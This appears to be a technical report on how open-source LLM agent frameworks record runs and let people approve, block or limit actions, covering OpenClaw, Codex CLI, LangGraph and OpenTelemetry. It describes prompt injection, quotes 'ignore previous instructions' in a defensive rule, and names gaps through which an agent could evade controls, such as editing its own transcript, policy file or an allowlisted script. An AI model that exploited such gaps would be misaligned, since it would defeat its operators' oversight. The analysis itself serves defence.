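# Transparency and oversight mechanisms in open-source LLM agent frameworks

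## What an agent framework is and what overseeing one involves

An LLM agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action, until it stops. An agent framework is the software that runs this loop, supplies the tools, keeps the state of the task between steps and applies limits. Anyone can read, modify and install an open-source framework, and people use these frameworks to build agents that answer email, edit code, browse the web or run commands.

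The model only produces text. The framework acts on that text, for example by deleting a file or sending a message, so it is the obvious place to record what an agent does and to stop it. Most practical questions about overseeing agents concern what the framework does at each step of the loop and who can see or change it.

### The agent loop

Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, makes a good example because one of its engineers has published the messages that pass back and forth. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a user who asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The run goes like this:

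1. Codex assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each accepts, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current directory, and the user's request.
2. Codex sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run an operation. Here the tool is a command line and the argument is `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file.
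4. Codex runs the command and ties the output to the call with a shared identifier.
5. Codex adds the call and its output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies with an ordinary message and no tool call.

One request can set off hundreds of tool calls before the agent's final message. In a shorter example from Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK documentation, the model runs a project's tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, then reports that all three pass. Anthropic counts this as four turns. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the agent's reply, which would make the same run one turn. Anyone comparing step limits or logs across frameworks therefore has to check what each framework counts.

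Some tools come with the framework, and others come from outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how agents discover and call tools that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software around language models, points out that without such a standard every new tool needs its own integration code. With MCP, an operator can add a weather service or a company database by naming it in a settings file.

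### Where to record a run and where to stop it

The most useful moment for oversight is between steps 3 and 4, when the tool call exists as data, with exact arguments, but has not yet run. A framework can compare the call with a permission rule, show it to a person in an approval prompt, or pass it to an automated reviewer, a model or classifier that decides in the person's place. OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, part of the documentation for a popular open-source assistant, names this moment `before_tool_call`, and a plug-in attached to it can block the call. After step 4, the framework can still withhold the result from the model, but it cannot undo an action such as sending an email.

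Limits on the whole loop cap its steps, running time or spending. Zhou and colleagues describe such caps as normal in production systems, because an agent without them can cycle indefinitely. A sandbox takes effect during step 4. It is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach, and it works without anyone having to judge whether a particular command is dangerous.

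Each pass through the loop also produces a prompt, a call and a result that can be recorded. The full record of one run is called a trace, and it consists of linked entries, called spans, for the individual operations. OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session, but a plug-in can alter a tool's result before OpenClaw stores it, for example to remove a password. The saved transcript therefore may not match what the tool returned.

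Even a complete trace of the loop leaves out a lot. If an agent runs a script, the framework may log only the command and its output, not what the script did in between. Tools reached through MCP are even harder to follow or contain. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only its own command-line tool, that MCP tools have to enforce their own safeguards, and that an MCP server can change its available tools in the middle of a conversation. In a long run, when the history approaches the amount of text the model can process at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Part of that version is encrypted, so a person reading it cannot see everything the model is working from.

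The best-known attack on agents, prompt injection, enters at step 5. Someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user. The attack can work because tool results go into the same prompt as everything else. Codex labels each message with a role that indicates how much weight it should get, but nothing in the loop forces the model to follow those labels.

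### The main open frameworks

Open frameworks divide roughly into libraries for programmers and finished agents that users can install and talk to. LangChain, a company that makes several of the libraries, further distinguishes between frameworks, runtimes and harnesses. A harness is a framework that comes with tools and prompts. People usually use "agent framework" for all of these.

LangChain's *LangGraph overview* presents the company's LangGraph library as a low-level runtime for long-running agents, in which a programmer can mix fixed steps with steps that the model chooses. OpenAI's Agents SDK runs the loop inside the developer's own application. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes one extra branch in the loop, where the model hands the task to another specialist agent. Microsoft Agent Framework succeeds two earlier Microsoft projects, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. Google's *Agent Development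 Kit (ADK) 2.0*, a Python library under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, arranges agents and ordinary code in a graph of steps. CrewAI's *Introduction* distinguishes Crews, teams of cooperating agents, from Flows, which give the programmer precise control over the order of work.

With a library, the developer chooses the tools, what gets logged and which steps need approval. Microsoft states in its documentation that whoever builds on the framework has to add their own content filters or other safety systems.

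Ready-made agents, such as OpenClaw, OpenHands, Hermes Agent and Codex CLI, come with most of those choices already made. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through chat apps such as Signal and Telegram. OpenHands is a software-engineering agent that edits code and runs commands. Hermes Agent, from the AI lab Nous Research, can start tasks on a schedule, spawn further agents to work in parallel and connect to any MCP server, according to the lab's *Hermes Agent*. The operator, the person or organisation that installs and configures the agent, can change its behaviour through settings but may never open them.

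In *Deep Agents vs LangChain vs LangGraph*, Runkle (2026) dates LangChain's first library to October 2022. In spring 2023, two experimental programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, ran OpenAI's models in a loop to write and work through their own task lists. The programs attracted enormous attention, but they often strayed from the task or repeated themselves. That June, OpenAI added function calling, which lets a model return a tool call in a fixed format, so frameworks no longer had to extract commands from free text. LangGraph followed in January 2024 for developers who wanted more control, and OpenHands began the same year under the name OpenDevin.

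The large companies entered the field in 2025. OpenAI released the Agents SDK and Codex CLI, Google released its kit, and Microsoft announced the Microsoft Agent Framework on 1 October (Stott, 2025). The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay, and it took its present name at the end of January 2026. By early March, about 247,000 GitHub users had starred it. Hermes Agent came out in February 2026, Microsoft announced version 1.0 of its framework in April (Microsoft, 2026), and OpenClaw 2.0 came out in August.

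These frameworks change quickly. Google (2026) released version 2.0.0 of its kit on 19 May and had reached version 2.15.1 by 25 November, so a statement about what a framework records or blocks applies only to a specific version.

Over the same years, models took over more decisions. LangChain's *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability* sorts the changes into three generations: simple chains of steps, then more elaborate workflows, then models that call tools in a loop. Runkle's example of a workflow is a rental application pipeline in which a model extracts the applicant's income, credit and rental history, and ordinary code then scores the application and approves it, rejects it or sends it to a person. Someone who reads that code knows nearly everything the system can do, whereas the code of a tool-calling loop shows which tools the model has but very little about what it will do with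 them. LangChain, which sells a tracing product, concludes that an agent's logic is found in its traces and not in its code. This seems right for the choices the model makes within its limits, but it goes too far as a general claim because code still sets those limits and determines which tools the model has.

### Transparency, oversight and who needs them

Transparency means being able to see what an agent did and why, while oversight means being able to change what it does. Either can exist without the other. An operator who reads yesterday's trace may see exactly how the agent deleted a folder but be unable to recover it. A user who is asked to approve a command they can't understand is able to refuse it but has no basis for deciding whether they should.

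It is easier to record what an agent did than why it did it. A framework can store tool calls exactly. In Bolin's example, however, the model's reasoning comes back to Codex as a readable summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so Codex cannot log the full reasoning even though its code is public. A trace can still suggest a cause through the order of events, such as when an agent forwards a confidential file right after reading an email that told it to.

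Oversight includes choosing tools and permissions before a run, interrupting the agent during it, and review and repair afterwards. Zhou and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a software setting that can be adjusted for each task and tool. Settings that require human involvement only work if someone is available. LangChain's own sales agent handles almost 10,000 requests a week, and Runkle reports that users start only 26% of them; the agent does the rest in the background, without a user asking. That figure covers one agent at one company, but when a background run like these needs approval, someone who did not start the task has to respond, or the run has to wait.

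Developers, operators and end users also need different things to oversee an agent. Suppose a small firm installs OpenClaw to answer its customers' messages. The project's developers know the code and can fix faults in it, but they do not see the firm's runs unless someone sends them a trace. The firm is the operator, which holds the transcripts and passwords and sets the permissions. An employee who gives the agent tasks is the end user and mostly sees its replies. OpenClaw adds summaries of tool use to a reply only in its more detailed display mode, and its fallback warning about a failed tool appears only if the user would otherwise get no reply. The diagnostics of failed attempts stay in the raw transcript.

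The customers are outsiders who cannot see the run, had no say in the settings, and may not know that an agent wrote to them. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop is both operator and user, but there are still outsiders. In early 2026, for example, a Malaysian model's photographs appeared without her consent on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents act for people. Outsiders get little attention in the technical literature. Zhou and colleagues define observability as making an agent's path visible to developers, operators and the agent itself. They cover protocols that stream a run's progress to the user's screen but describe nothing comparable for outsiders.

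### Open code, open weights and a visible run

"Open" can mean three things here, which are easy to confuse. Open code means anyone can read the framework's source. Open weights means anyone can download the model's parameters and run the model on their own hardware. A visible run means a particular person can see what a particular agent did.

Codex CLI's code is open, but it uses a closed model by default. A developer can instead connect Microsoft's framework to Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models locally, so that no outside company withholds the model's reasoning text. Open code can also run on someone else's computers, as in the hosted service OpenAI sells, where it runs the Codex loop for customers.

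Open source code lets people check that a setting works as documented and add a missing log or safeguard. It does not show what a particular installation did, because that also depended on the model the operator chose, the plug-ins, the MCP services the agent could reach and the text it read. Finding out requires a surviving record of the agent's actions, and a closed product could also show its users a full trace.

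Running an agent locally can make its use harder to study. The website *Hermes Agent* advertises that all data stays on the user's machine, with no telemetry. This protects privacy but leaves outside researchers with no central record of how people use the agent or how often it goes wrong.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Documentation and source code can show whether a feature exists, how it works and whether it is on by default, but not whether operators leave it on or whether anyone reads what it records. Reviews that compare many agents show how common a feature is, within the limits of what the makers publish. Researchers who build and test a prototype show that a technique can work and how much time or computing power it needs, but only on tasks they picked themselves.

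Experiments are better for finding out whether oversight catches anything. Researchers who plant a dangerous action know it should be stopped, so they can count how often a person or an automated reviewer stops it. However, participants may be more alert than someone approving the fortieth command of the afternoon. Records of ordinary use include such routine approvals, but they seldom show which approved actions were mistakes. They also come mostly from companies that run closed products, because those companies hold the logs. Incidents prove that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but they give no failure rate because nobody counts the uneventful runs. Adversarial tests do give a failure rate, but only for the attacks the testers chose.

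How well a result from a closed product applies to open frameworks depends on what it measured. A finding about how people respond to approval prompts probably applies wherever the prompts look similar and appear about as often. A catch rate for one company's automated reviewer applies only if an open framework can use the same reviewer and give it the same information.

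## What the documentation says frameworks record

A framework that runs the agent loop holds every prompt, tool call and result in memory. Tracing code copies some of that into a record that remains after the run ends. Default settings mostly determine how much it copies, and they differ widely between frameworks. OpenAI's Agents SDK uploads full messages to OpenAI unless the developer changes a setting, while other frameworks export nothing until someone turns tracing on.

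### How a framework builds a trace

When a run begins, the framework creates a trace and gives it an identifier. It then opens a span when each operation starts and closes it when the operation ends. Every span includes its own identifier, the trace's identifier, and the identifier of its parent, which is the operation that started it. A viewer can use the parent identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, even if the spans arrive out of order. Each span also has a name, a start and end time, a status, and a set of attributes. Attributes are named values, such as the model used or the number of tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and providers bill for.

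In the OpenAI Agents SDK, each new span goes under whichever span is currently open, so developers do not have to link them by hand. OpenAI's *Tracing module*, the reference for this part of the code, lists what each type of span stores:

- An agent span has the agent's name, its tools and the other agents it can hand work to.
- A generation span has the model, its settings, the input, the output and the token usage.
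- A function span has a tool's name, input and output.
- A guardrail span, for an automatic check on inputs or outputs, has only the check's name and whether it triggered, so it does not show what the check objected to.

The code for function spans exports any output that Python treats as false, such as an empty list or the number zero, as a blank. Someone reading the trace may then be unable to tell whether a mail search found no messages or its result was never recorded.

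OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide to the company's closed, hosted Agents API, includes a real run. One user message led to 97 seconds of work by a main agent and two subagents, with 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. The subagents took 24 and 21 seconds but overlapped, so adding up the durations would overstate the elapsed time. The run used 252,468 tokens, about 99% of them input, mainly because the loop resends its growing history at each step. Open frameworks with the same kind of loop should show a similar imbalance, though the exact share depends on the task.

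Finished spans go to an exporter, which sends them to a file, a database or a monitoring service. OpenObserve, which sells such a service, explains that the Agents SDK collects spans in the background and uploads them to OpenAI every few seconds. To stop this upload, a developer has to replace the default exporter, not just add a second one.

A crash can destroy the spans still waiting for upload, which are the ones closest to the crash. OpenAI also tells developers who write their own trace processors to handle errors internally so that these errors do not disrupt the agent. If recording fails, the agent therefore keeps working without a record. This is sensible for a debugging tool, but an operator who needs evidence of every action would want the agent to stop when recording fails.

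### The OpenTelemetry conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for traces and other data about running software. Its semantic conventions fix the names of spans and attributes, so that someone can search for tool calls in the same way whether they came from LangGraph or CrewAI. The conventions for generative AI define several kinds of span:

- A model span covers one request to a model. For a chat model, its operation name is `chat`.
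- An `execute_tool` span covers one tool call.
- An `invoke_agent` span covers an agent's work on a request, and usually contains the model and tool spans.
- An `invoke_workflow` span covers a process in which ordinary code sets the path through several agents or steps.
- MCP spans cover messages between an agent and an MCP server, including tool calls.

The last two are recent. According to the version history in Greptime (2026), a database company's overview, MCP spans arrived in version 1.39 and `invoke_workflow` in version 1.41. Version 1.41 also distinguished agents running inside the same program from agents the program calls on another service.

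Each attribute has a requirement level. Instrumentation, the code that produces the spans, must record required attributes, and conditionally required ones when their condition holds. It should normally include recommended attributes and add opt-in attributes only if someone asks for them. The table summarises the main fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* as they stood in April 2026.

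| Span | Required, always or under a condition | Recommended | Opt-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model call | Operation and provider; requested model, conversation ID and error type where they apply | Token counts, responding model, reason the model stopped, settings such as temperature | Instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |
| `execute_tool` | Operation; error type if the call failed | Tool name, type and description; call ID | Arguments, result |
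| `invoke_agent` | Operation and provider; agent name, ID and version where available | Token counts, reason the model stopped | Instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |

A trace can follow the conventions fully and still omit all text from the user, the model and the tools. The April version only recommended recording the tool's name, although version 1.41 requires it in the span name.

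The fields for a tool span also omit oversight decisions, such as whether a person approved the call, which permission rule allowed it, or what an automated reviewer concluded. Unless a framework adds its own fields, a command that someone read and approved looks the same in the trace as one that ran automatically.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) call can produce one span in the agent's framework and another in the MCP server. The agent's side connects them by putting the trace identifiers in a request field called `_meta`. The MCP project has accepted this practice in a final standards document. OpenObserve points out that it works for both local and remote servers because it does not rely on web headers. The server still has to read the field and export its own spans.

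OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI appear to be still in development, so developers should expect names to change. The official overview, *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, gave their status as "Development" in April 2026, and Greptime found no public timetable for changing that in May. OpenTelemetry later moved the work to a separate repository, as its notice *Moved* announces. TrueFoundry (2026), a vendor of AI infrastructure, checked the new repository on 21 August and found the conventions still marked "Development", with no official release. Business Tech Navigator reports that the working group has released a stable specification, but the official status is better evidence than this news report.

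Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, existing instrumentation should keep using its old version of the conventions by default and offer the newest one through a setting. Two frameworks that support OpenTelemetry can therefore use different names for the same thing, and a search for one name will miss runs recorded under the other.

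Someone also has to write the code that translates each framework's operations into these names. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial work for every new framework, with more whenever the framework changes. It also reports ongoing tests of whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with people reviewing the plan and the finished code.

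### An example: archiving old newsletters

Suppose a user tells an email agent, "Archive newsletters older than 30 days." The agent has one tool to search the mailbox and another to archive messages. The trace below is invented, but its times and token counts are plausible for a short run.

| Span | Parent | Start | Duration | Input tokens | Output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. `invoke_agent mail_assistant` | none | 0.0 s | 13.0 s | 12,025 | 685 |
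| 2. `chat` | 1 | 0.0 s | 1.8 s | 1,850 | 45 |
| 3. `execute_tool search_mail` | 1 | 1.8 s | 0.9 s | – | – |
| 4. `chat` | 1 | 2.7 s | 6.7 s | 4,775 | 600 |
| 5. `execute_tool archive_messages` | 1 | 9.4 s | 2.2 s | – | – |
| 6. `chat` | 1 | 11.6 s | 1.4 s | 5,400 | 40 |

The first model call returns a search request. The search result adds 2,880 tokens to the history, so the second call has a much larger input. The second call takes longest because the model writes out the identifier of every message to archive. The third call produces the reply to the user.

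With message content switched off, a reader can see that the agent searched once and archived something once, in 13 seconds and without an error. The tool names suggest that it deleted nothing, and the 600 output tokens in span 4 hint at a long list of messages. But the reader can't see what the user asked for, what the agent searched for or which messages left the inbox, so they can't tell whether the agent did the job correctly.

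With content recording switched on, the mistake is easy to find. The agent searched for messages more than 30 days old that contained the word "unsubscribe". The search returned 48 messages, three of which were electricity bills with an unsubscribe link at the bottom. Span 4 contains all 48 identifiers, the archive tool accepted them, and the agent told the user that it had archived 48 newsletters. Someone reading the trace can now move the bills back. The trace shows that the model had the bills' subject lines when it made the list, but not why it left the bills in.

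A middle setting is to record only the arguments of the archive call. The operator then has the 48 identifiers and can undo the whole operation without keeping a second copy of anyone's subject lines. The conventions allow this because tool arguments and model messages are separate opt-in fields, but a particular framework may offer only a single switch for all content.

Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns that token counts do not always mean the same thing and need converting before they go into a cost report. One reason is caching, where the provider reuses text it has recently processed. OpenTelemetry's input count should include cached tokens, but some providers report them separately. If 4,700 of the 5,400 input tokens in span 6 came from a cache, instrumentation that copied only the uncached figure would show 700. An operator comparing two agents' usage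 could then conclude that the agents behaved differently when only the counting method differed.

### What frameworks record by default

The OpenAI Agents SDK records the most without any setup. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, tracing is on by default in normal server-side use, and a trace usually includes model calls, tool calls with their outputs, guardrails and handoffs between agents. Traces appear in a dashboard on OpenAI's website. A separate setting controls whether they include the inputs and outputs of models and tools, and it defaults to true in the code of a GitHub change (2025). The guide does not specify how long traces are kept.

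In *Sensitive data in logs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that disabling tracing kept information off the dashboard's Traces page, but that the same information still appeared on the Logs page. Two other settings, meant to keep model and tool data out of the SDK's own logs, did not help. This is probably because OpenAI's servers keep their own records of model requests, which the SDK's settings do not control.

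LangGraph sends nothing to LangSmith, LangChain's closed-source tracing service, until the operator supplies a key and sets an environment variable. After that, LangSmith receives inputs and outputs unless the operator hides them. As of 2025, the hosted version of LangSmith kept traces for 14 days, or 400 days with extended retention. Members of the operator's workspace can read them. A LangGraph program can also save checkpoints, copies of its state that let it resume after an interruption. These may contain messages even if tracing is off.

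Microsoft's framework comes closest to the OpenTelemetry rule. According to its 2025 documentation, developers turn on instrumentation themselves, and a second setting, off by default, controls whether prompts, responses, tool arguments and results are recorded. Developers use an exporter to send the spans to a service of their choice, and whoever runs that service decides how long to keep them and who has access.

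OpenClaw saves full session transcripts to the operator's computer by default. Any person or program that can read the user account's files, including malware, can read the transcripts. They stay there until the operator or a clean-up setting removes them. OpenClaw also sends each prompt to the model provider, so the conversation does not stay only on the operator's computer.

Mozilla.ai's any-agent is an open library that gives several agent frameworks a common interface. According to its *Tracing* page, each run returns a trace in OpenTelemetry's format directly to the program that started it. Unless the developer adds an exporter, the trace lasts only as long as the program keeps it.

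| Framework | Recorded without setup | Content by default | Location | Retention | Readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | OpenAI's servers | No period in the tracing guide | OpenAI and people with dashboard access |
| LangGraph with LangSmith | No | Yes, once on | LangChain's servers, or the operator's own under some plans | 14 or 400 days when hosted (2025) | LangChain and workspace members |
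| Microsoft Agent Framework | No (2025) | No | Developer's choice | Set by the storage service | People with access to that service |
| OpenClaw | Yes | Yes | Operator's computer | Until someone or a clean-up setting deletes it | Anyone with access to the files |
| any-agent | Yes, as an object in the program | Depends on the trace settings | The program's memory | Until the program discards it | The developer's code |

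These defaults apply to the frameworks alone, and an add-on can change them. *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, a third-party package, records prompts and completions by default because this makes outputs easier to debug and evaluate. According to *Data Privacy*, from the error-monitoring company Sentry, its agent integrations also collect content by default, including prompts, instructions, responses, tool arguments and tool results, unless the developer turns this off. A product with OpenTelemetry in its name may therefore not follow OpenTelemetry's privacy default. An operator has to check the framework, each add-on and the model provider separately.

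### Complete records and privacy

OpenTelemetry leaves content out because of storage costs, regulation, and the need to control access to user data separately from operational data. The newsletter run shows why separate access matters. An engineer investigating slow requests at the email company should not read a customer's mail, but with content switched on, the trace shows the senders and subjects of 48 messages. The senders never agreed to this and probably don't know that the agent exists.

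The loop also causes the trace to record the same data repeatedly. The list of messages appears three times, first as the search tool's output and then in the input to each of the next two model calls. In a run with a hundred steps, an early message could appear in nearly every model span. If a customer asks the company to delete their data, the company has to find all of these copies, as well as any in exported traces and backups.

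Leaving content out of traces also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the user notices a missing electricity bill six weeks later, a service that keeps traces for 14 days will already have deleted the record. A longer retention period would not help if the trace had only tool names and times, because identifying and reversing the mistake requires the same data that makes a trace intrusive.

For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry suggests that the framework store messages separately and put only a reference to them in the trace. Engineers can then see the timings without opening the messages, while a smaller group can open them to investigate a complaint. This limits who sees the content but not how much is stored. It also needs more setup than a single switch, and in April 2026 OpenTelemetry had not yet settled on a common way to record the references.

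Even when a company wants full records, the volume of traces can leave gaps, because many systems keep only a sample. Some decide which traces to keep when a span starts. That decision can take into account the type of operation and the model, but not what the agent does later, such as archiving the wrong messages. OpenTelemetry recommends that code for storing content separately run whether or not the trace is sampled. This could save the messages from a bad run, but not the timings and structure that a trace would have recorded.

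### Logs that reveal tampering

The discussion so far assumes that nobody has changed the record. An ordinary log is a file or a set of database rows, which the operator can usually edit and, in a dispute with a customer, may have a reason to. OpenTelemetry recommends that custom content-handling code be able to modify spans and messages before storage. An operator could use such code to remove an embarrassing tool call as well as a password. An agent with unrestricted command-line access may also be able to change its own transcript if the account it runs under owns the file.

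A hash-chained log makes later changes easier to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a different one. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes "48 archived" to "45 archived" in entry 4, that entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in entry 5.

*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source Python package that Brian Kuan designed to run inside an agent and write one line to a file for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. Anyone with the file can check the chain of records without a key, an account or the operator's permission. OpenTelemetry's tool spans leave out approvals.

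Zorz writes that the chain shows nobody has altered or reordered the entries, but cannot show that none are missing, since an operator could delete a day's entries and rebuild the chain. The operator could hide alterations the same way. Calculating a fingerprint requires no secret, so an operator who changes entry 4 can correct the fingerprint in every later entry, and the new file will pass the check. If only the operator holds the chain, it therefore catches accidental damage and careless editing, but not changes by an operator who rebuilds it.

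The solution is an outside witness that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. Suppose the witness stores these values after entry 5. If the operator later changes entry 4 and rebuilds the chain, the fingerprint of entry 5 no longer matches the witness's copy. Deleting an entry also changes the count. The witness has to be independent, because one run by the operator gives a customer no extra assurance. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but it holds regardless of who provides the service.

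Even a good witness cannot verify what happened before an entry reached it. The operator can still rewrite entries made since the witness's last visit. If the developer forgot to connect a tool to the recorder, or the agent did something inside a script that the recorder did not capture, there is no entry. A faulty or rigged recorder can also write a false entry, which the chain will preserve unchanged.

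For privacy, Halo-record keeps raw arguments out of the log and instead stores a fingerprint of the values and a redacted summary. It uses pattern matching to find common kinds of secrets and personal data, so it may miss unusual secrets. In the newsletter example, someone who already had a list of 48 message identifiers could check whether it matched what the agent had sent to the archive tool. But the fingerprint could not reproduce the list, so the operator would need another copy of it to put the messages back.

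Kuan says most adopters of Halo-record so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out, although some standards and insurers have begun to call for tamper-evident logs. Halo-record can take its entries from OpenTelemetry spans and from LangChain, so an operator can add it to an existing agent without replacing the framework. Its entries then depend on the framework's settings, so if the spans omit tool arguments, Halo-record has none to fingerprint.

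## What the documentation says people can stop, approve or limit

An operator who wants the email agent to leave bills alone can say so in its instructions, remove its archive tool, add a rule that blocks some archive calls, require a person's approval before it archives, or run it in an environment that limits what it can access. These controls act at different points in the agent loop, and most are optional. LangGraph pauses for a person only where a developer has put a pause in the code. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's own machine without requiring approval.

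### Instructions in the prompt and rules in code

The easiest control is to put instructions in the prompt. digitalknk's *Security Patterns*, a user's guide to running OpenClaw, recommends adding a short block of rules to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for the model. Under these rules, the model should treat web pages and emails as untrusted, never reveal secrets, and watch for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", even when their spelling is scrambled.

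The model may well follow these rules, but no code checks its tool calls against the file, so the framework will run a call even if it breaks a rule.

A permission rule in the framework's code applies regardless of what the model has read. If the operator has denied the delete tool and an email leads the model to try to delete everything, the only result is a failed call.

Prompt instructions are still useful because code can check only what a call contains. A model with the subject lines in its context has enough information to apply the instruction "Never archive a bill," but the archive call contains only 48 message identifiers. To enforce the same limit, code would have to look up each message and apply a definition of a bill, such as a list of senders, which would miss a new electricity supplier. An operator who needs a firm limit usually has to accept a cruder one, such as no more than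 20 messages per call, or only messages from approved newsletters.

Enforcement also fails if the agent can rewrite the rules. OpenClaw kept its policy in a JSON file in the user's home directory in April 2026, according to *Exec approvals*, its guide to command approvals. The late November version of the guide describes a policy stored in a database, but warns that an approved command can change any file the system's permissions allow. A script approved for another purpose could probably change the policy if it ran under the account that owns the database.

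OpenClaw uses a similar distinction to decide what counts as a security bug. It excludes reports of prompt injection unless the injection gets past an enforced boundary. This is partly reasonable, because nobody can promise that a model will ignore every hidden instruction. But an installation with default settings has few enforced boundaries. If a malicious email led the agent to run a destructive command on such an installation, a report of the incident would apparently be out of scope.

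### Which tools the agent gets

An operator can avoid many of these problems by not offering a tool at all. OpenClaw applies its tool policy before its sandbox rules, so a denied tool stays unavailable whether or not the agent runs in a sandbox. A profile for a messaging agent can leave out the command line, even if the approval settings would allow commands. Since version 2.0, operators can also choose MCP servers, skills (add-on packages that teach an agent a task) and web search for each session, in apps that offer those controls.

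Removing a tool does little if the agent can do the same job with a more general one. An agent without a delete tool can still write a script that deletes messages if it has a command line and the mailbox password. To prevent this, the operator also has to remove or restrict the command line.

The remaining tools can also do harm in normal use. In the newsletter example, the agent archived three electricity bills with a tool it was supposed to have. The user could get them back because the tool didn't delete messages.

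### Permission rules and allowlists

OpenClaw has detailed rules for commands that run on the host, which is the operator's real machine rather than a sandbox. It originally controlled these commands with two settings. `security` determines which commands may run: none (`deny`), those on a list (`allowlist`) or any (`full`). `ask` determines when a person has to approve a command: never (`off`), when it isn't on the list (`on-miss`) or every time (`always`). Newer versions combine the two settings into the five modes described in OpenClaw's *Permission modes*.

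| Mode | Command on the allowlist | Any other command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `deny` | Does not run | Does not run |
| `allowlist` | Runs | Does not run |
| `ask` | Runs | A person decides |
| `auto` | Runs | An automated reviewer decides or asks a person |
| `full` | Runs | Runs |

No mode asks about every command. An operator who wants that has to keep the two older settings and choose `always`.

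Each agent has its own allowlist of programs. An entry can be a program's name, such as the search tool `rg`, or the path to one copy of it. A name matches only the copy that the system finds through its usual search path, so it does not match a program called `rg` that the agent has just saved in the current folder. When the agent joins several commands on one line, each command has to pass the allowlist check.

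An entry can also restrict a program's arguments. For example, an entry for `python3` with the argument pattern `^safe\.py$` lets the agent run `python3 safe.py` but doesn't match `python3 other.py`. The restriction stops working if the list also has an entry for `python3` with no pattern, because OpenClaw falls back to the broader entry.

OpenClaw can let a few text filters, such as `head` and `wc`, run without an allowlist entry if they only process text that another command passes to them. An operator can add `sort`, but OpenClaw then blocks its `-o` option, which writes the result to a file and could overwrite an existing one.

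Most allowlists grow through approval prompts, where a user can choose to always allow a command. In April 2026, this choice added the program's path to the list, which by default did not check arguments. By that description, a user who permanently approved `git status`, which only displays information, would also have approved `git push --force`, which can overwrite a team's work. Since version 2.0, the choice covers the command only when it runs with the same arguments in the same folder. OpenClaw stopped accepting older entries created by its approval prompts, so users had to approve those commands again.

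Permanent approval of an MCP tool is much broader. For agents that run on OpenAI's Codex through OpenClaw, it covers every call that one agent makes to one tool on one server, whatever the arguments. A user who permanently approves a call to archive two newsletters would therefore also approve a call to archive the whole inbox.

An allowlist can't stop an approved program from doing something harmful. The entry for `safe.py` specifies the file's name, and the documented format has no field for its contents, so an agent that can edit `safe.py` can probably change what the rule permits.

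### How OpenClaw's defaults changed

OpenClaw's documentation changed several times in 2026 on two easily confused questions: whether OpenClaw asks before running a command, and what it does when it needs to ask but can't reach anyone, which OpenClaw calls the fallback.

The January version of *Exec approvals*, published under the project's earlier name, Clawdbot, gave refusal as the fallback. It included a sample settings file with `security` set to `deny`, but this is not evidence that a new installation blocked commands by default in January. The sample is an example of a strict policy, and it still appears in the November documentation next to a statement that the default is `full`.

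By April, the same guide described running host commands without prompts as "now the default host behavior". The settings were `full` for security, `off` for asking and `full` for the fallback, so a command would run even if a prompt was necessary and nobody could answer it. The guide's introduction contradicted this by still giving refusal as the fallback. The May version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* listed the same three settings.

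According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the documentation shipped with the June version, the fallback is again refusal unless the operator changes it. In late November the defaults were `full`, `off` and refusal.

The June change matters to operators who have turned prompts on, for example when an agent needs approval overnight. It makes almost no difference on a default installation, because OpenClaw doesn't ask for approval of ordinary commands and so never needs the fallback. The fallback had the same cautious setting in January and November, so comparing only that setting would miss that OpenClaw now runs most commands without asking.

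OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, a blog post about the newer `auto` mode, defends running without prompts for trusted local automation and for agents already inside an external sandbox. The post calls this too blunt to be the only good answer for everyday use, but OpenClaw keeps it as the default and makes `auto` optional. People who see too many prompts may stop reading them, which is a good reason to show fewer. However, a default mainly affects people who never open the settings, and they seem the least likely to have built the sandbox that the argument relies on.

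### Automated checks

In `auto` mode, a command that isn't on the allowlist goes to an automated reviewer. The blog post lists what the reviewer receives:

- the command and its arguments
- the working directory
- the names of environment variables, without their values
- the machine on which the command would run
- a parser's analysis of the command

The reviewer can use a different model from the agent, so an operator could run the agent on a small local model and pay for a stronger one only when a command needs review. At first, the reviewer could approve a low-risk command for a single run. Riskier or ambiguous commands went to a person, as did any command for which the reviewer timed out or gave an unreadable answer.

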